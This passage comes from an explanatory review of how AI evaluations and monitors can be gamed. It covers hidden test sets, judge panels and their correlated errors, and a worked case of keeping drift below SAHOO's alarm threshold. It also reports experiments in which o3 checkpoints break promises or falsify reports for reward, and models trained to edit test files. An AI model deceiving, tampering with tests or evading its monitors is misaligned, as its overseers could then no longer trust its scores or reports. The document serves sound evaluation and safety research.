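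The losses were small, however. With k up to 32, they were at most about 0.006 a round, while the models' performance ranged from roughly 0.25 to 0.55. Under the worst settings in a wider set of runs, with k up to 64, the loss added up to about 8 over 200 rounds, or 0.04 a round. The losses were probably small partly because tasks overlap. If 400 tasks draw on only eight skills, a developer who prepares for some tasks also improves on many others.

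The formula for k* poorly predicted the best sample size in the simulation. When ρ was 0.01, it gave 9.7, but the best value was 3. When ρ was 0.1, it gave 11.5, but the best value was 34, although a wide range of values did almost as well. The simulation also used σ = √2, or about 1.4, which is too large for scores between 0 and 1, because their standard deviation cannot exceed 0.5. The simulation is therefore much better evidence for the direction of the trade-off than for any particular number.

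The simulation leaves out some things that would slow the leakage, such as the time real developers need to retrain a model. But correction is harder in practice than in the simulation. HELM, a well-known public collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 new ones in five years, while researchers were publishing hundreds a year. If ρ is as low as 0.01, the formula gives a k* of 0.7 for σ = 0.3, so the evaluator should draw a single task. The resulting score would have a standard error of 0.3, which makes it of little use to anyone reading a leaderboard.

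The theory is even less encouraging about a model in training, which makes so many scored attempts that it would use up a pool of 400 tasks almost immediately.

Tests can also leak without anyone studying past rounds. To test a proprietary model, an evaluator usually sends questions through the developer's interface, where the developer can read them. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) warns that even with a contract and a promise to keep no logs, the questions may end up in later training data. It proposes a testing environment that uses cryptography and secure hardware to keep each side's secrets from the other. This would prevent that kind of leak, but developers could still draw conclusions about the test from whatever the evaluator publishes.

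### When hiding the rule makes it less accurate

Secrecy can also do harm before anything has leaked. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies a bank that screens loan applicants. The bank expects applicants to change their features and sets its bar high enough to allow for this, but keeps it secret, so applicants have to infer it from the results of people they know.

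Suppose an applicant is qualified if a certain feature is at least 0, and that approval is worth the effort of raising the feature by up to 2 points. If the bank sets the bar at 2 and publishes it, it makes no mistakes, because the applicants who reach the bar are exactly the qualified ones. Now suppose the bank hides the bar and applicants guess that it is at 1.9. Everyone between 0 and 1.9 moves up to 1.9, those between 1.9 and 2 stay where they are because they think they have already passed, and the bank rejects both groups.

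If the feature follows a standard normal distribution, only 0.6% of applicants start between the guessed bar and the true one, but the bank wrongly rejects 48% of all applicants. Guessing too high does much less damage. If applicants think the bar is at 2.1, only the roughly 4% who start between 0 and 0.1 give up.

Ghalme and colleagues call the increase in error the price of opacity. If f is the bank's rule and f̂ is the applicants' guess at it, then

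$$\text{price of opacity} = \mathrm{err}(f, \hat f) - \mathrm{err}(f, f)$$

They prove that secrecy increases the bank's errors whenever the share of applicants whose result it changes is more than twice the published rule's error rate. All of these applicants would pass under the published rule but fail under the hidden one. Rejecting the qualified ones adds errors, while rejecting the unqualified ones removes errors. The bank can't remove more errors than the published rule made, so when the group is more than twice that number, the added errors must outnumber the removed ones.

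In a simulation with normally distributed applicants, keeping the classifier secret added about 0.5 to its error rate when each applicant had seen only a few results. The added error levelled off at about 0.3 once they had seen 100, even though their guesses about the classifier were by then almost exact. Ghalme and colleagues also simulated applicants' responses with 20,222 real loan requests from the lending platform Prosper. Secrecy added about 9 percentage points of error when applicants had seen few examples, and still added about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. Applicants with few contacts on the platform did worst because they had less to learn from.

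Hiding a rule can also reduce a bank's errors. If many unqualified applicants would pass the published rule, hiding it can keep some of them out because they don't know how to pass. Ghalme and colleagues constructed a simulated population in which this happened. They also prove that a bank that knows how applicants will respond to a hidden rule can learn an accurate one. The harm therefore comes from hiding a rule that works only if people know it. An AI benchmark can have the same fault if its hidden tests check for a program's output in a particular file and the instructions don't mention this, because a model that solves the problem correctly can still fail.

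Repeating decisions does not necessarily solve the problem. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) considers applicants who know only past rules, such as the cutoff scores that universities publish after each admissions round. If applicants respond to a weighted average of past rules, the bound on the decision-maker's mistakes grows by a factor of 1/(1 − γ) or k_in. γ measures how long applicants' memories are, and k_in is the largest number of starting positions from which applicants can reach any one position. A γ of 0.9, for example, makes the first factor 10.

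### Showing the draw before the response

An evaluator can choose a rule at random and still show it to applicants before they respond. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2024) compares drawing the rule after each applicant has responded with drawing it first and showing it to the applicant.

Their main example has one central position linked to several outer ones, say ten. An applicant can move along one link. Each of ten possible rules accepts a different outer position, and the evaluator picks one rule at random with equal probability. A qualified applicant who starts at the centre and sees the rule moves to the right position and gets in. If the applicant knows only the odds, they have to guess, and the evaluator wrongly rejects them nine times in ten. An unqualified applicant who starts at an outer position gets in one time in ten whether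 or not the rule is hidden, so hiding it only hurts the qualified applicant.

Changing the odds of the hidden draw doesn't help if an adversary knows them and chooses who applies next. If some position has at least a one-half chance of acceptance, the adversary sends an unqualified applicant who can use it. If no position does, the adversary sends a qualified applicant to the centre. Either way, the evaluator has at least a one-half chance of being wrong, so over 1,000 applicants it should expect at least 500 mistakes. Each applicant causes a mistake for at most one of the ten fixed rules, so the best fixed rule makes at most 100.

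When applicants see the draw, Ahmadi and colleagues give a method whose mistakes exceed those of the best fixed rule by at most an amount proportional to

$$T^{2/3}\,(\ln |H|)^{1/3}$$

where T is the number of applicants and H is the set of possible rules. The excess per applicant therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows. This assumes that the adversary chooses all the applicants in advance. If the adversary can adapt, the excess grows roughly as T to the power 3/4, which is still slower than T. The method works by occasionally accepting everyone. In those rounds nobody has a reason to move, so the evaluator sees applicants' true features and can calculate how every rule would have done.

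Randomness still matters here, because without it the adversary knows exactly which rule is coming and the evaluator can be wrong about every applicant. Ahmadi and colleagues show that it helps to hide the randomly drawn rule from the adversary and then reveal it to the applicant.

### Why the models disagree

The models that favour hiding and those that favour openness differ mainly in what a good subject has to do. In the evaluation game, society wants the developer to work on every task, and a developer who doesn't know the test will do roughly that. In Braverman and Garg's lottery, qualified applicants only have to stay where they are, and everyone knows the odds. Good subjects lose nothing in either case by not knowing the outcome. But the bank's qualified applicants have to reach a particular threshold, and the applicant at the centre has to find a particular position, so both need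 to know their target.

Ahmadi and colleagues explain the difference by the parties' interests. The evaluator and a qualified applicant both want the applicant to get in, so information helps them cooperate. Only the adversary is an opponent, and it makes sense to keep an opponent guessing. They also assume the worst possible sequence of applicants, whereas Braverman and Garg's evaluator knows the population. Against the worst sequence, even a lottery that gives nobody a reason to move can be wrong about a quarter of the time.

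An evaluator of AI systems often doesn't know whether a model is honestly trying to do well, like the qualified applicant, or is an opponent looking for a shortcut or hiding its ability. The sensible compromise is to reveal what an honest system needs, such as the task, the required format and what counts as success, and to hide what mainly helps a dishonest one, such as which grader will check which answer. Detailed marking criteria are hard to classify because they help both.

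### Who checks the evaluator

Evaluators have interests of their own, which the analysis so far has ignored, and hidden metrics make those interests harder to detect. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) objects that a private benchmark gives its curator sole control over access, updates and scoring. A curator could, for instance, choose only questions that one model answers correctly and another gets wrong. If two models each answer 60% of questions correctly and their mistakes are independent, the first will be right and the second wrong on 24% of all questions. A test made up of only those questions would give the first model a score of 100% and the second zero.

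Secrecy can also distort a benchmark without any bad intent. Dave and colleagues simulated the AI market and found that private test sets could narrow or widen the gap between scores and user satisfaction, depending on where the hidden part shifted the scoring credit. Outsiders would struggle to notice such a shift. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) points out that a closed benchmark also makes it harder to tell why a score changed, and still lets developers try many versions in private and publish only the best result.

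Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that decision-makers use the threat of gaming as an excuse. Officials in New York City, for example, have defended the secrecy of the school admissions lottery partly on the grounds that parents would game it. According to Cofone and Strandburg, disclosure seriously increases harmful gaming only if four conditions hold:

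- the metric is imperfect enough to leave room for gaming;
- the disclosure concerns something that the subject can change;
- changing it is worth the effort;
- the change raises the score without a matching improvement in real merit.

These conditions rule out many excuses for secrecy when the subjects are people, who can't change their age or their past. They rule out fewer for a language model, which can easily change almost anything about its output. The two middle conditions will then usually hold, so the argument for openness depends on how good the metric is. But plenty of information is still safe to publish. Cofone and Strandburg suggest starting with error rates, which reveal little about how to game a system, and requiring more disclosure if those rates look suspicious. Decision-makers could also show the easily gamed details only to an auditor.

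Another objection is that secrecy is fragile. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) apply this lesson to AI in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*. They accept that hiding how a system works can make it harder to attack, but argue that relying on this as the main protection is risky and can create a false sense of security. A hidden benchmark has this weakness because someone who obtains the whole test set can prepare for all of it at once, whereas repeated scores leak information gradually. The evaluator may not notice, since the higher scores would look like progress.

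One reply is to publish the procedures but not the questions in current use, which *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues can improve accountability. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a privacy benchmark for agents that operate graphical interfaces, follows this approach. It publishes the metric definitions, judging scripts and a public set of tasks, and ties each private evaluation to fixed versions of the data and code. It releases only overall scores from the private set, and does not run that set on a model whose host can't give adequate guarantees about keeping or reusing the data.

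The evaluator can even publish the entire pool and the rule for drawing from it, keeping only the draw secret. Modern cryptography similarly uses public ciphers and secret keys. If someone steals a draw, the evaluator loses one round and can draw again, whereas a stolen private pool takes much longer to replace. Outsiders can check the pool for bias and, once the evaluator reveals the draw, recompute the score. If the draw also comes from a public source of randomness, the evaluator can't quietly choose a convenient result, which addresses the commitment problem that Braverman and Garg identified.

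If the pool is public, developers have no reason to prepare for anything outside it, and a model could memorise the answers to a small one. The pool therefore has to be very large, or consist of published templates from which the evaluator generates fresh questions after the model is final.

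## Theory: which errors a panel of metrics removes

An evaluator who runs several metrics has to combine their scores into one score or verdict, and the rule for combining them determines how many metrics a system has to game. For language models, the metrics are often judges (other language models prompted to score an output) or reward models (models trained to predict which outputs people prefer). Most of the theory uses judges and reward models as examples, but it applies to any panel of metrics.

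### Ways to combine scores

The simplest rule is to take the mean. The strictest is to take the minimum, which ignores every score except the lowest. Between them is the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, use the variance of the scores as the penalty:

$$R = \bar r - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}(r_j - \bar r)^2$$

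Here r₁ to r_J are the scores from the J members, r̄ is their mean and λ sets the size of the penalty. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) subtracts the standard deviation instead, and also tries the median.

Imagine five judges that score answers from 0 to 1 and all give an honest answer 0.5. The system could instead write a poor answer, worth 0.2, that includes a trick. Each judge that the trick fools gives it 1, and the others give it 0.2. The combined score then depends on the rule and on how many judges the trick fools:

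| Rule | 1 fooled | 2 fooled | 3 fooled | 4 fooled | 5 fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Median | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The trick is worth using if it scores above 0.5. It has to fool two judges under the mean, three under the variance penalty or the median, four under the standard deviation penalty, and all five under the minimum, so none of these rules helps against a trick that fools every judge.

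The mean does better here than it often would, because no judge can score an answer above 1. Reward model scores usually have no upper limit, so one badly mistaken score can outweigh the rest. This is why Coste and colleagues don't count the mean as a cautious rule. The minimum works as long as at least one judge doesn't overrate the answer, and that judge can be a different one for each answer.

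The minimum of the judges' scores is noisier than the mean. If the five judges make independent, normally distributed errors with variance σ², the error of their mean has variance 0.20σ² and the error of their minimum has variance 0.45σ². The mean is therefore better at ranking honest answers, although the minimum is better against a system that can fool a few judges.

The minimum and the median also need scores with a common zero point. Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers, and only the difference between the two scores affects training, so each model's scores for a given prompt can be shifted by any constant. If one model's scores are all ten points below the others', the minimum is always that model's score and the other models have no effect. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a training term that pushes the two scores in each pair to sum to zero.

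These rules guard only against inflated scores. If the evaluator takes the minimum, a system trying to score low, perhaps to stay under a capability limit, has to underperform on only one test. Taking the maximum is safer in that case, because the system then has to underperform on every test.

Under unanimous pass, an output passes only if every member of the panel passes it, which amounts to taking the minimum of yes-or-no verdicts. Researchers use this rule to check mathematical proofs. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) explains that a model is unlikely to find a given error in a proof on any one reading but rarely flags an error that isn't there. If a checker spots a real error 30% of the time, at least one of five independent checks will spot it 83% of the time. A majority of the five will spot it only 16% of the time, less often than a single check would.

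Every extra check is another chance to reject sound work. If a proof must pass every check, and each check independently flags a sound proof 5% of the time, five checks reject 23% of sound proofs and sixteen reject 56%. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) treats the number of checks as a way to trade wrongly rejected proofs against wrongly accepted ones. In tests with 16 judgements per solution, *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) found that requiring all 16 to pass often rejected more sound solutions than a preset cap allowed, which made the rule unusable.

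All of these percentages assume independent checks. If a model can never detect a certain error, five readings by that model will all miss it.

### How much averaging removes

How far a panel falls short of independence is easiest to calculate for the mean. Let judge j's score be the output's true quality q plus an error e_j. Each error averages zero and has variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Here there are J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances that average ρσ². Dividing by J² gives the variance of the mean error ē:

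$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{J\sigma^2 + J(J-1)\rho\sigma^2}{J^2} = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{\rho(J-1)}{J}\right)$$

J independent judges would have a variance of σ²/J. The effective number of judges is the number of independent ones that would give the same variance as the actual panel:

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

We can split each judge's error into a part c that all the judges share and a part u_j that is specific to judge j. The shared part accounts for a fraction ρ of the variance. Averaging over J judges divides the variance of the specific parts by J but leaves the shared part unchanged.

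At ρ = 0.6, the mean error of five judges has variance 0.68σ², so they count as 5/3.4, or 1.47, independent judges. Ten count as 1.56 and a hundred as 1.66. As J grows, the effective number rises towards a limit of 1/ρ, or 1.67.

The result long predates language models. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones, and called the upper bounds on that number "remarkably low". A correlation of 0.6 is realistic. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured 0.56 and 0.60 on two datasets for a panel of one GPT, one Claude and one Grok model, so the three are worth about 1.4 independent judges. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports averages of 0.49 to 0.71 for a pool of 13 judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*,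 found a lower correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which still limits a panel of any size to the equivalent of about 2.6 independent judges.

By the same formula, lowering the correlation between judges can improve a panel more than adding judges. Adding a sixth judge at ρ = 0.6 raises the effective number of judges from 1.47 to 1.5, while keeping five judges and lowering ρ to 0.3 raises it to 2.27. Negative correlation would be better still. For example, if one judge overrates long answers and another underrates them by the same amount, their average has no length bias.

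The effective number describes the variance of the mean, but unanimous pass depends on how often all the judges are wrong together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that pairwise correlations can't determine how often that happens for three or more members. For example, three judges might each be wrong on half of all outputs, with no correlation between any two of them. If their errors are fully independent, all three are wrong on one output in eight. With the same error rates and pairwise correlations, all three are never wrong together if the number of wrong judges is always even, and they are all wrong on one output in four if it is always odd.

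Chen gave 67 models a set of mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on the same 5.2% of the problems. That is about 2.5 times the share that a standard statistical model predicted from the models' pairwise correlations.

The measured correlation between judges can fall even as a panel gets worse. Hossain and colleagues constructed a test in which a group of judges with a shared bias increasingly swung the majority to the wrong answer. As this happened, the average correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the apparent effective number of judges in the panel of ten rose from 3.4 to 6.0.

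### What search does with the remaining error

Even if the error in a panel's average score is usually small, it can do harm when a system searches for outputs on which the error is large. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) gives the main result on this. It analyses best-of-K selection, in which a system keeps whichever of K candidates has the highest average score R, and how far R overstates that candidate's quality q.

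They assume that the average error z has mean zero and that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. The error of the chosen candidate can't exceed the largest error among the K. For any positive number t,

$$E\left[\max_k z_k\right] \le \frac{1}{t}\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}E\left[e^{t z_k}\right] \le \frac{\log K}{t} + \frac{t v}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 log K / v), which gives

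$$E[R - q] \le \sqrt{2v\log K}$$

If the errors are normally distributed, v is the variance of the mean error from the earlier formula. For K = 100, the bound is 3.03σ with one judge, 2.50σ with five judges at ρ = 0.6, and 1.36σ with five independent judges. An unlimited number of judges at ρ = 0.6 would lower it only to 2.35σ.

The two formulas imply that a panel searched K^(J_eff) times has the same bound as one judge searched K times. With one judge, the bound reaches 3.03σ after the system has drawn 100 candidates. It reaches that level after 100⁵, or ten billion, candidates with five independent judges, but after only about 870 with five judges at ρ = 0.6, which is a modest number for a language model.

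Ordinary noise usually produces less overstatement than the bound allows. If quality and error are independent and normal, and quality varies as much as a single judge's error, the overstatement at K = 100 is about 1.77σ with one judge, 1.32σ with the five correlated judges and 0.46σ with the five independent ones. The quality of the chosen output also keeps rising with K in this case, although more slowly than its score. Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and K under the same assumptions, and the overstatement never exceeded 56% of its bound.

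They also bound the loss of quality compared with the best of the K candidates, at 2√(2v log K). Only errors that differ between answers to the same prompt can add to this loss. If all the judges overrate every answer to one prompt by a point, the scores are too high but the system still picks the same answer.

The bound also holds for a system that looks at its earlier scores before it writes the next candidate, but only if the average error still has mean zero given everything the system has seen. A measurement-aware system can break this condition with its first candidate, before any search. If it knows that all five judges overrate a confident tone, it can write in that tone, which makes the expected error positive. Afrin and Shihab acknowledge that training can also break the condition by moving a model towards outputs that the judges misjudge, and that adversarial errors can make their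 estimates far too optimistic. Their theorem therefore describes blind selection among candidates much better than deliberate gaming.

### Why agreement is not evidence of safety

It would be convenient if evaluators could detect shared errors from the scores themselves. Afrin and Shihab prove that they can't, and the proof is short. Take any quantity h that varies from output to output and averages zero. Add it to the true quality and subtract it from every judge's error:

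$$q' = q + h, \qquad e_j' = e_j - h, \qquad q' + e_j' = q + e_j$$

A panel can give the same scores whether one answer is better or all the judges share a bias towards it. For example, suppose five judges all give one answer 0.8 and another 0.6. The first answer may be better by 0.2, or the two may be equally good and the first may contain flattery that adds 0.2 to every judge's score. No calculation on the ten scores can distinguish these cases, and collecting more scores from the same judges wouldn't help.

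Disagreement is no substitute, because it measures only the errors that judges don't share. Let D be the average squared distance between the judges' scores and their mean. If the judges have no separate biases on the prompt as a whole, then

$$E[D] = \sigma^2(1-\rho)\,\frac{J-1}{J}$$

The expected disagreement among judges and the variance of their mean error add up to exactly σ², the variance of a single judge's error. For judges of a given individual accuracy, less disagreement therefore means more error in the average. With five judges and σ = 1, raising the error correlation ρ from 0 to 0.9 reduces expected disagreement from 0.80 to 0.08 and raises the variance of the mean error from 0.20 to 0.92. The scores alone don't show whether judges agree because they are all accurate or because they share errors. When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared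 with the 99.99% expected if their errors had been independent.

Penalties for disagreement have a serious weakness. They reduce the reward for tricks that fool only some of the judges, but not for tricks that fool all of them. Training under such a penalty therefore gives a system more incentive to find tricks that fool every judge.

Several methods estimate shared error from scores, but each relies on an extra assumption. *CARE* (2026) looks for several hidden factors behind the judges' scores and generally takes the strongest one to be quality. This is reasonable for ordinary outputs, but a system that has learned to flatter every judge could make flattery the strongest factor. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) assumes that a single common factor accounts for all the shared error, and describes this assumption as untestable.

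A more promising approach is to change the outputs, for example by writing the same content at two lengths. Any difference in score must then come from the length. This avoids an assumption made by one method in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), which corrects for judges' preference for elaborate answers by assuming that these answers are no better on average. If they are better, the correction removes credit for real quality. But changing the outputs works only for biases that the evaluator has thought of.

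### What an outside anchor adds

The other option is to use an anchor, a separate measure of quality such as an exact check of a numerical answer, or a rating from a human expert or from a judge outside the panel. If the anchor is perfect, subtracting its score from the panel's score gives the panel's error, including the part its metrics share.

If the anchor has an error η of its own, with variance τ², the evaluator sees ē − η instead of ē. When the two errors are independent, the variance of this difference is Var(ē) + τ². The anchor's noise looks exactly like an error that all the judges share, so the panel seems worse than it is. A second anchor can correct this. If its error is independent of the first anchor's and of the judges', then

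$$\mathrm{Cov}(\bar e - \eta_1,\; \bar e - \eta_2) = \mathrm{Var}(\bar e)$$

because every other term averages zero. In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab with a true variance of 0.625 and τ² = 1, one anchor gave an estimate of 1.626 and two gave 0.623.

An anchor cannot reveal an error that it shares with the panel. If it overrates flattery exactly as much as the judges do, the error cancels in the subtraction and the panel appears sound. A second anchor with the same fault would agree with the first, so it would not expose the error either. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend anchors that work by different mechanisms, such as an exact verifier and a held-out judge, and warn against treating closely related language models as independent.

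Using anchors with statistical confidence also takes a lot of data. With 80 pairs of answers, Afrin and Shihab's estimate was so uncertain that it guaranteed nothing, and they calculate that a useful guarantee would take about 100,000 pairs. The estimate also holds only for outputs like those in the sample, so it goes out of date as training changes the model.

An evaluator can rarely check every output against an anchor, so this is a natural place to combine the two defences. If the evaluator picks which outputs to check at random, after the system has produced them, the system can't limit its gaming to outputs that won't be checked.

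### A health metric with four components

The Goal Drift Index is a mean of the kind analysed above, with unequal weights. It comes from Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, a framework for monitoring a model that improves itself in repeated cycles. The index compares the model's current answers with its original ones in four ways:

- semantic drift is the distance between the two answers' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning;
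- distributional drift is the distance between the spread of recent embeddings and the original spread;
- structural drift is the change in features such as length, number of lines and use of lists;
- lexical drift is the change in how often each word or piece of a word appears.

Treating each component as running from 0 to 1, the index is

$$\mathrm{GDI} = 0.38\,\Delta_{\text{sem}} + 0.29\,\Delta_{\text{dist}} + 0.21\,\Delta_{\text{struct}} + 0.12\,\Delta_{\text{lex}}$$

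and the alarm goes off above 0.44. Sahoo and colleagues chose the weights and the threshold to match human labels of drift on a small set of calibration tasks.

If a system holds three components at zero, even maximal drift in the fourth gives an index of at most 0.38, which is below the alarm threshold of 0.44. Maximal drift in two components can also stay below the threshold, since distributional and lexical drift together reach only 0.41. Under the published formula, misalignment can therefore go undetected in a single component, although Sahoo and colleagues argue that measuring four kinds of drift makes this difficult.

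If the evaluator instead draws one of the four components uniformly at random for each check and applies the threshold of 0.44 to that component alone, maximal drift in one component triggers the alarm with probability 1/4 per check. Over ten independent checks, the probability of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 0.94. Drawing one component and averaging all four give the same expected score, but they differ here because an alarm is a yes-or-no decision.

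Checking all four components separately would do better still, and would take little extra work because the index already requires all four. It would catch maximal drift in any one component on the first check, as well as everything the index catches, since a weighted average can't exceed its largest component. The drawback is false alarms, because Sahoo and colleagues set the threshold of 0.44 for the average, and a single component probably varies more than the average. Each component would therefore need its own threshold. The random draw has the same problem.

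This follows from the formula, but nobody has shown a model doing it. In ordinary use the components probably move together, because an answer with a different meaning usually has different words. Sahoo and colleagues say that components can drift separately but don't report how often they do. The index averaged about 0.34 in their tests, so a system that held three components at zero would be unusual. Keeping distributional drift at zero during large semantic drift would be especially hard, since both are calculated from embeddings. The framework also has other stopping rules, such as halting when an answer violates all of its explicit constraints. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that a system designed to evade the index might succeed, and leave robustness against such systems to future work.

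Averaging the components, drawing one at random and checking each separately all miss drift that no component measures. If a model's advice changes from "choose A over B" to "choose B over A", the words and layout stay the same and the embedding may hardly change. The index also measures only change, so a model whose original answers were already misaligned can score zero on all four components by not changing.

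## Experiments: whether models act on what they believe the grader rewards

Much of the theory so far assumes a system that has beliefs about its grader and acts on them. It is hard to tell from ordinary behaviour whether a model does this. If the user wants working code and the grader rewards it, a model that serves the user and a model that serves the grader will write the same code. They behave differently only when the grader rewards something that the user or the developer doesn't want.

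A model's written reasoning does not reliably show whether it acts on its beliefs about the grader. Some models discuss their graders unprompted, but a model can also act on a belief it never writes down, and long reasoning often leaves it unclear which thought led to the action. A better test is to change what the model believes about the grader and see whether its behaviour changes.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether models act on what they believe the grader rewards. They define reward-seeking as the extent to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what earns reward. Their use of "grader" includes monitors that watch a deployed model.

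A high score alone doesn't show that a model is a reward-seeker, because training can reinforce behaviour that exploits flaws in the scoring even if the model doesn't know how it is scored. For example, a program that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing game learned to circle and hit targets for points instead of finishing the race. Conversely, a reward-seeker can behave well as long as it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

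The definition covers a model that wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification by its developers. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* uses the term more narrowly, for an AI that wants a high reward on the current episode (roughly, the task it is working on).

### Implanting opposite beliefs

The method is called contrastive synthetic document fine-tuning. It has five steps:

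1. The researchers describe a fictional world in which the grader rewards one style of Python code and a rival authority prefers the opposite style.
2. A language model turns this description into about 4,600 documents for each authority, including news articles, company memos and academic papers.
3. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the model under study on both sets of documents, about 20 million tokens in all.
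4. They fine-tune a second copy on documents in which the two authorities have swapped preferences.
5. They give both copies the same programming tasks, without mentioning either preference, and compare the code.

The documents describe what each authority prefers but not how AI models respond, so they give the model no behaviour to imitate. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, by contrast, the documents described Claude as either often exploiting its reward or never doing so.

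Højmark and colleagues used three matters of coding style. For example, a Python programmer can build a list with a loop or with a one-line expression called a comprehension. The rival authority was the users of AI models, OpenAI's leadership, or an invented EU law that served as a control. If R is the rate at which a copy uses style f, G is the grader and D is the rival, then

$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

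Suppose a model writes comprehensions 90% of the time when it believes that the grader rewards them and users prefer loops, and 20% of the time when it believes the reverse. The gap is 70 percentage points, and it is positive because the model favours the grader. A model that favours users has a negative gap. The gap is zero if the model ignores both preferences or gives them equal weight, so it measures the grader's influence relative to that of users.

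The rival is necessary because a model can infer one authority's wishes from another's. In early trials, where the documents described only one authority, Højmark and colleagues gave documents about an EU law favouring comprehensions to a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with EU law, and wrote comprehensions. Its behaviour changed by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described, so the change didn't reveal whom it was trying to please. A model that cares only about users could likewise learn that graders reward comprehensions and assume that users like them too. It can't easily assume this if the documents also describe users who want loops.

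### Checking the method on known models

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, each to please a different authority: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version favoured the authority it was trained to please over every other. For example, when choosing between comprehensions and loops, the version trained to please the grader favoured the grader over users by 81 points.

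The user-pleasing version failed the check on three other sets of tasks, where it slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues put this down mainly to weak training. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and training moved it towards users on all four sets.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. On new examples of the kind of task used in training, the user-pleasing version sided with users 72% of the time, the grader-pleasing version sided with the grader 67% of the time, and the leadership-pleasing version sided with leadership 70% of the time. So the training worked on familiar tasks, but either it didn't carry over to the others or the method overstates the grader's influence there. Comparing two versions of one model is therefore safer than relying on the size of one gap, because a bias in the documents should affect both versions.

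### Breaking a promise for reward

The main experiment followed o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, through part of its reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues used four checkpoints, copies that OpenAI saved at different stages of a training run to improve capabilities, before any safety training. They fine-tuned 36 models from each checkpoint, one for each combination of three styles, six pairs of authorities and two directions.

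Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whichever other authority the grader was compared with. The gaps between the other authorities changed much less, so the model had not simply become more responsive to any authority in the documents. The rise was clear on short Python tasks but uncertain on a set of standard programming exercises. On tasks that combined code with an ethical dilemma, the grader's gap over users probably shrank.

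A preference about quotation marks is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one task, the model needs a file-editing tool to finish its work, but to get permission to use any such tool it has to promise a supervisor that it will never use that one. It can keep the promise and fail, or break it and finish. For each checkpoint, one copy learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. They broke the promise at these rates:

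| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The model's belief that the grader rewards finishing multiplied its odds of breaking a promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern in a second task, in which the model could falsify a report to a regulator.

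The late checkpoint broke promises about as often before the fine-tuning, so the documents didn't teach it to do so. The 9% is striking because those documents described a leadership that wanted the task finished at any cost, yet the model still kept its promise when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Because its honesty depended on that belief, it could disappear if the model came to believe that nobody was grading honesty. One limitation is that the documents described situations much like the test, so the model didn't have to apply its new beliefs to anything very different.

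### After training that rewards cheating

Redwood Research had separately trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, another model with public weights, by rewarding code that passed automatic tests. Both learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. Højmark and colleagues measured how much beliefs about the grader affected these models' choice between comprehensions and loops. Averaged over the three rivals, the gap was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the version that learned to edit the tests. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15.

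This is better evidence of cause and effect than the o3 results, because each comparison is between the same model with and without a specific kind of training. gpt-oss-120b seems to have learned something general about satisfying graders, rather than only the trick of editing test files. The implanted documents never mentioned that trick, yet the model's beliefs about a grader's taste in Python mattered more after training than before. Blind selection can therefore produce a measurement-aware system, or at least make a model much more measurement-aware.

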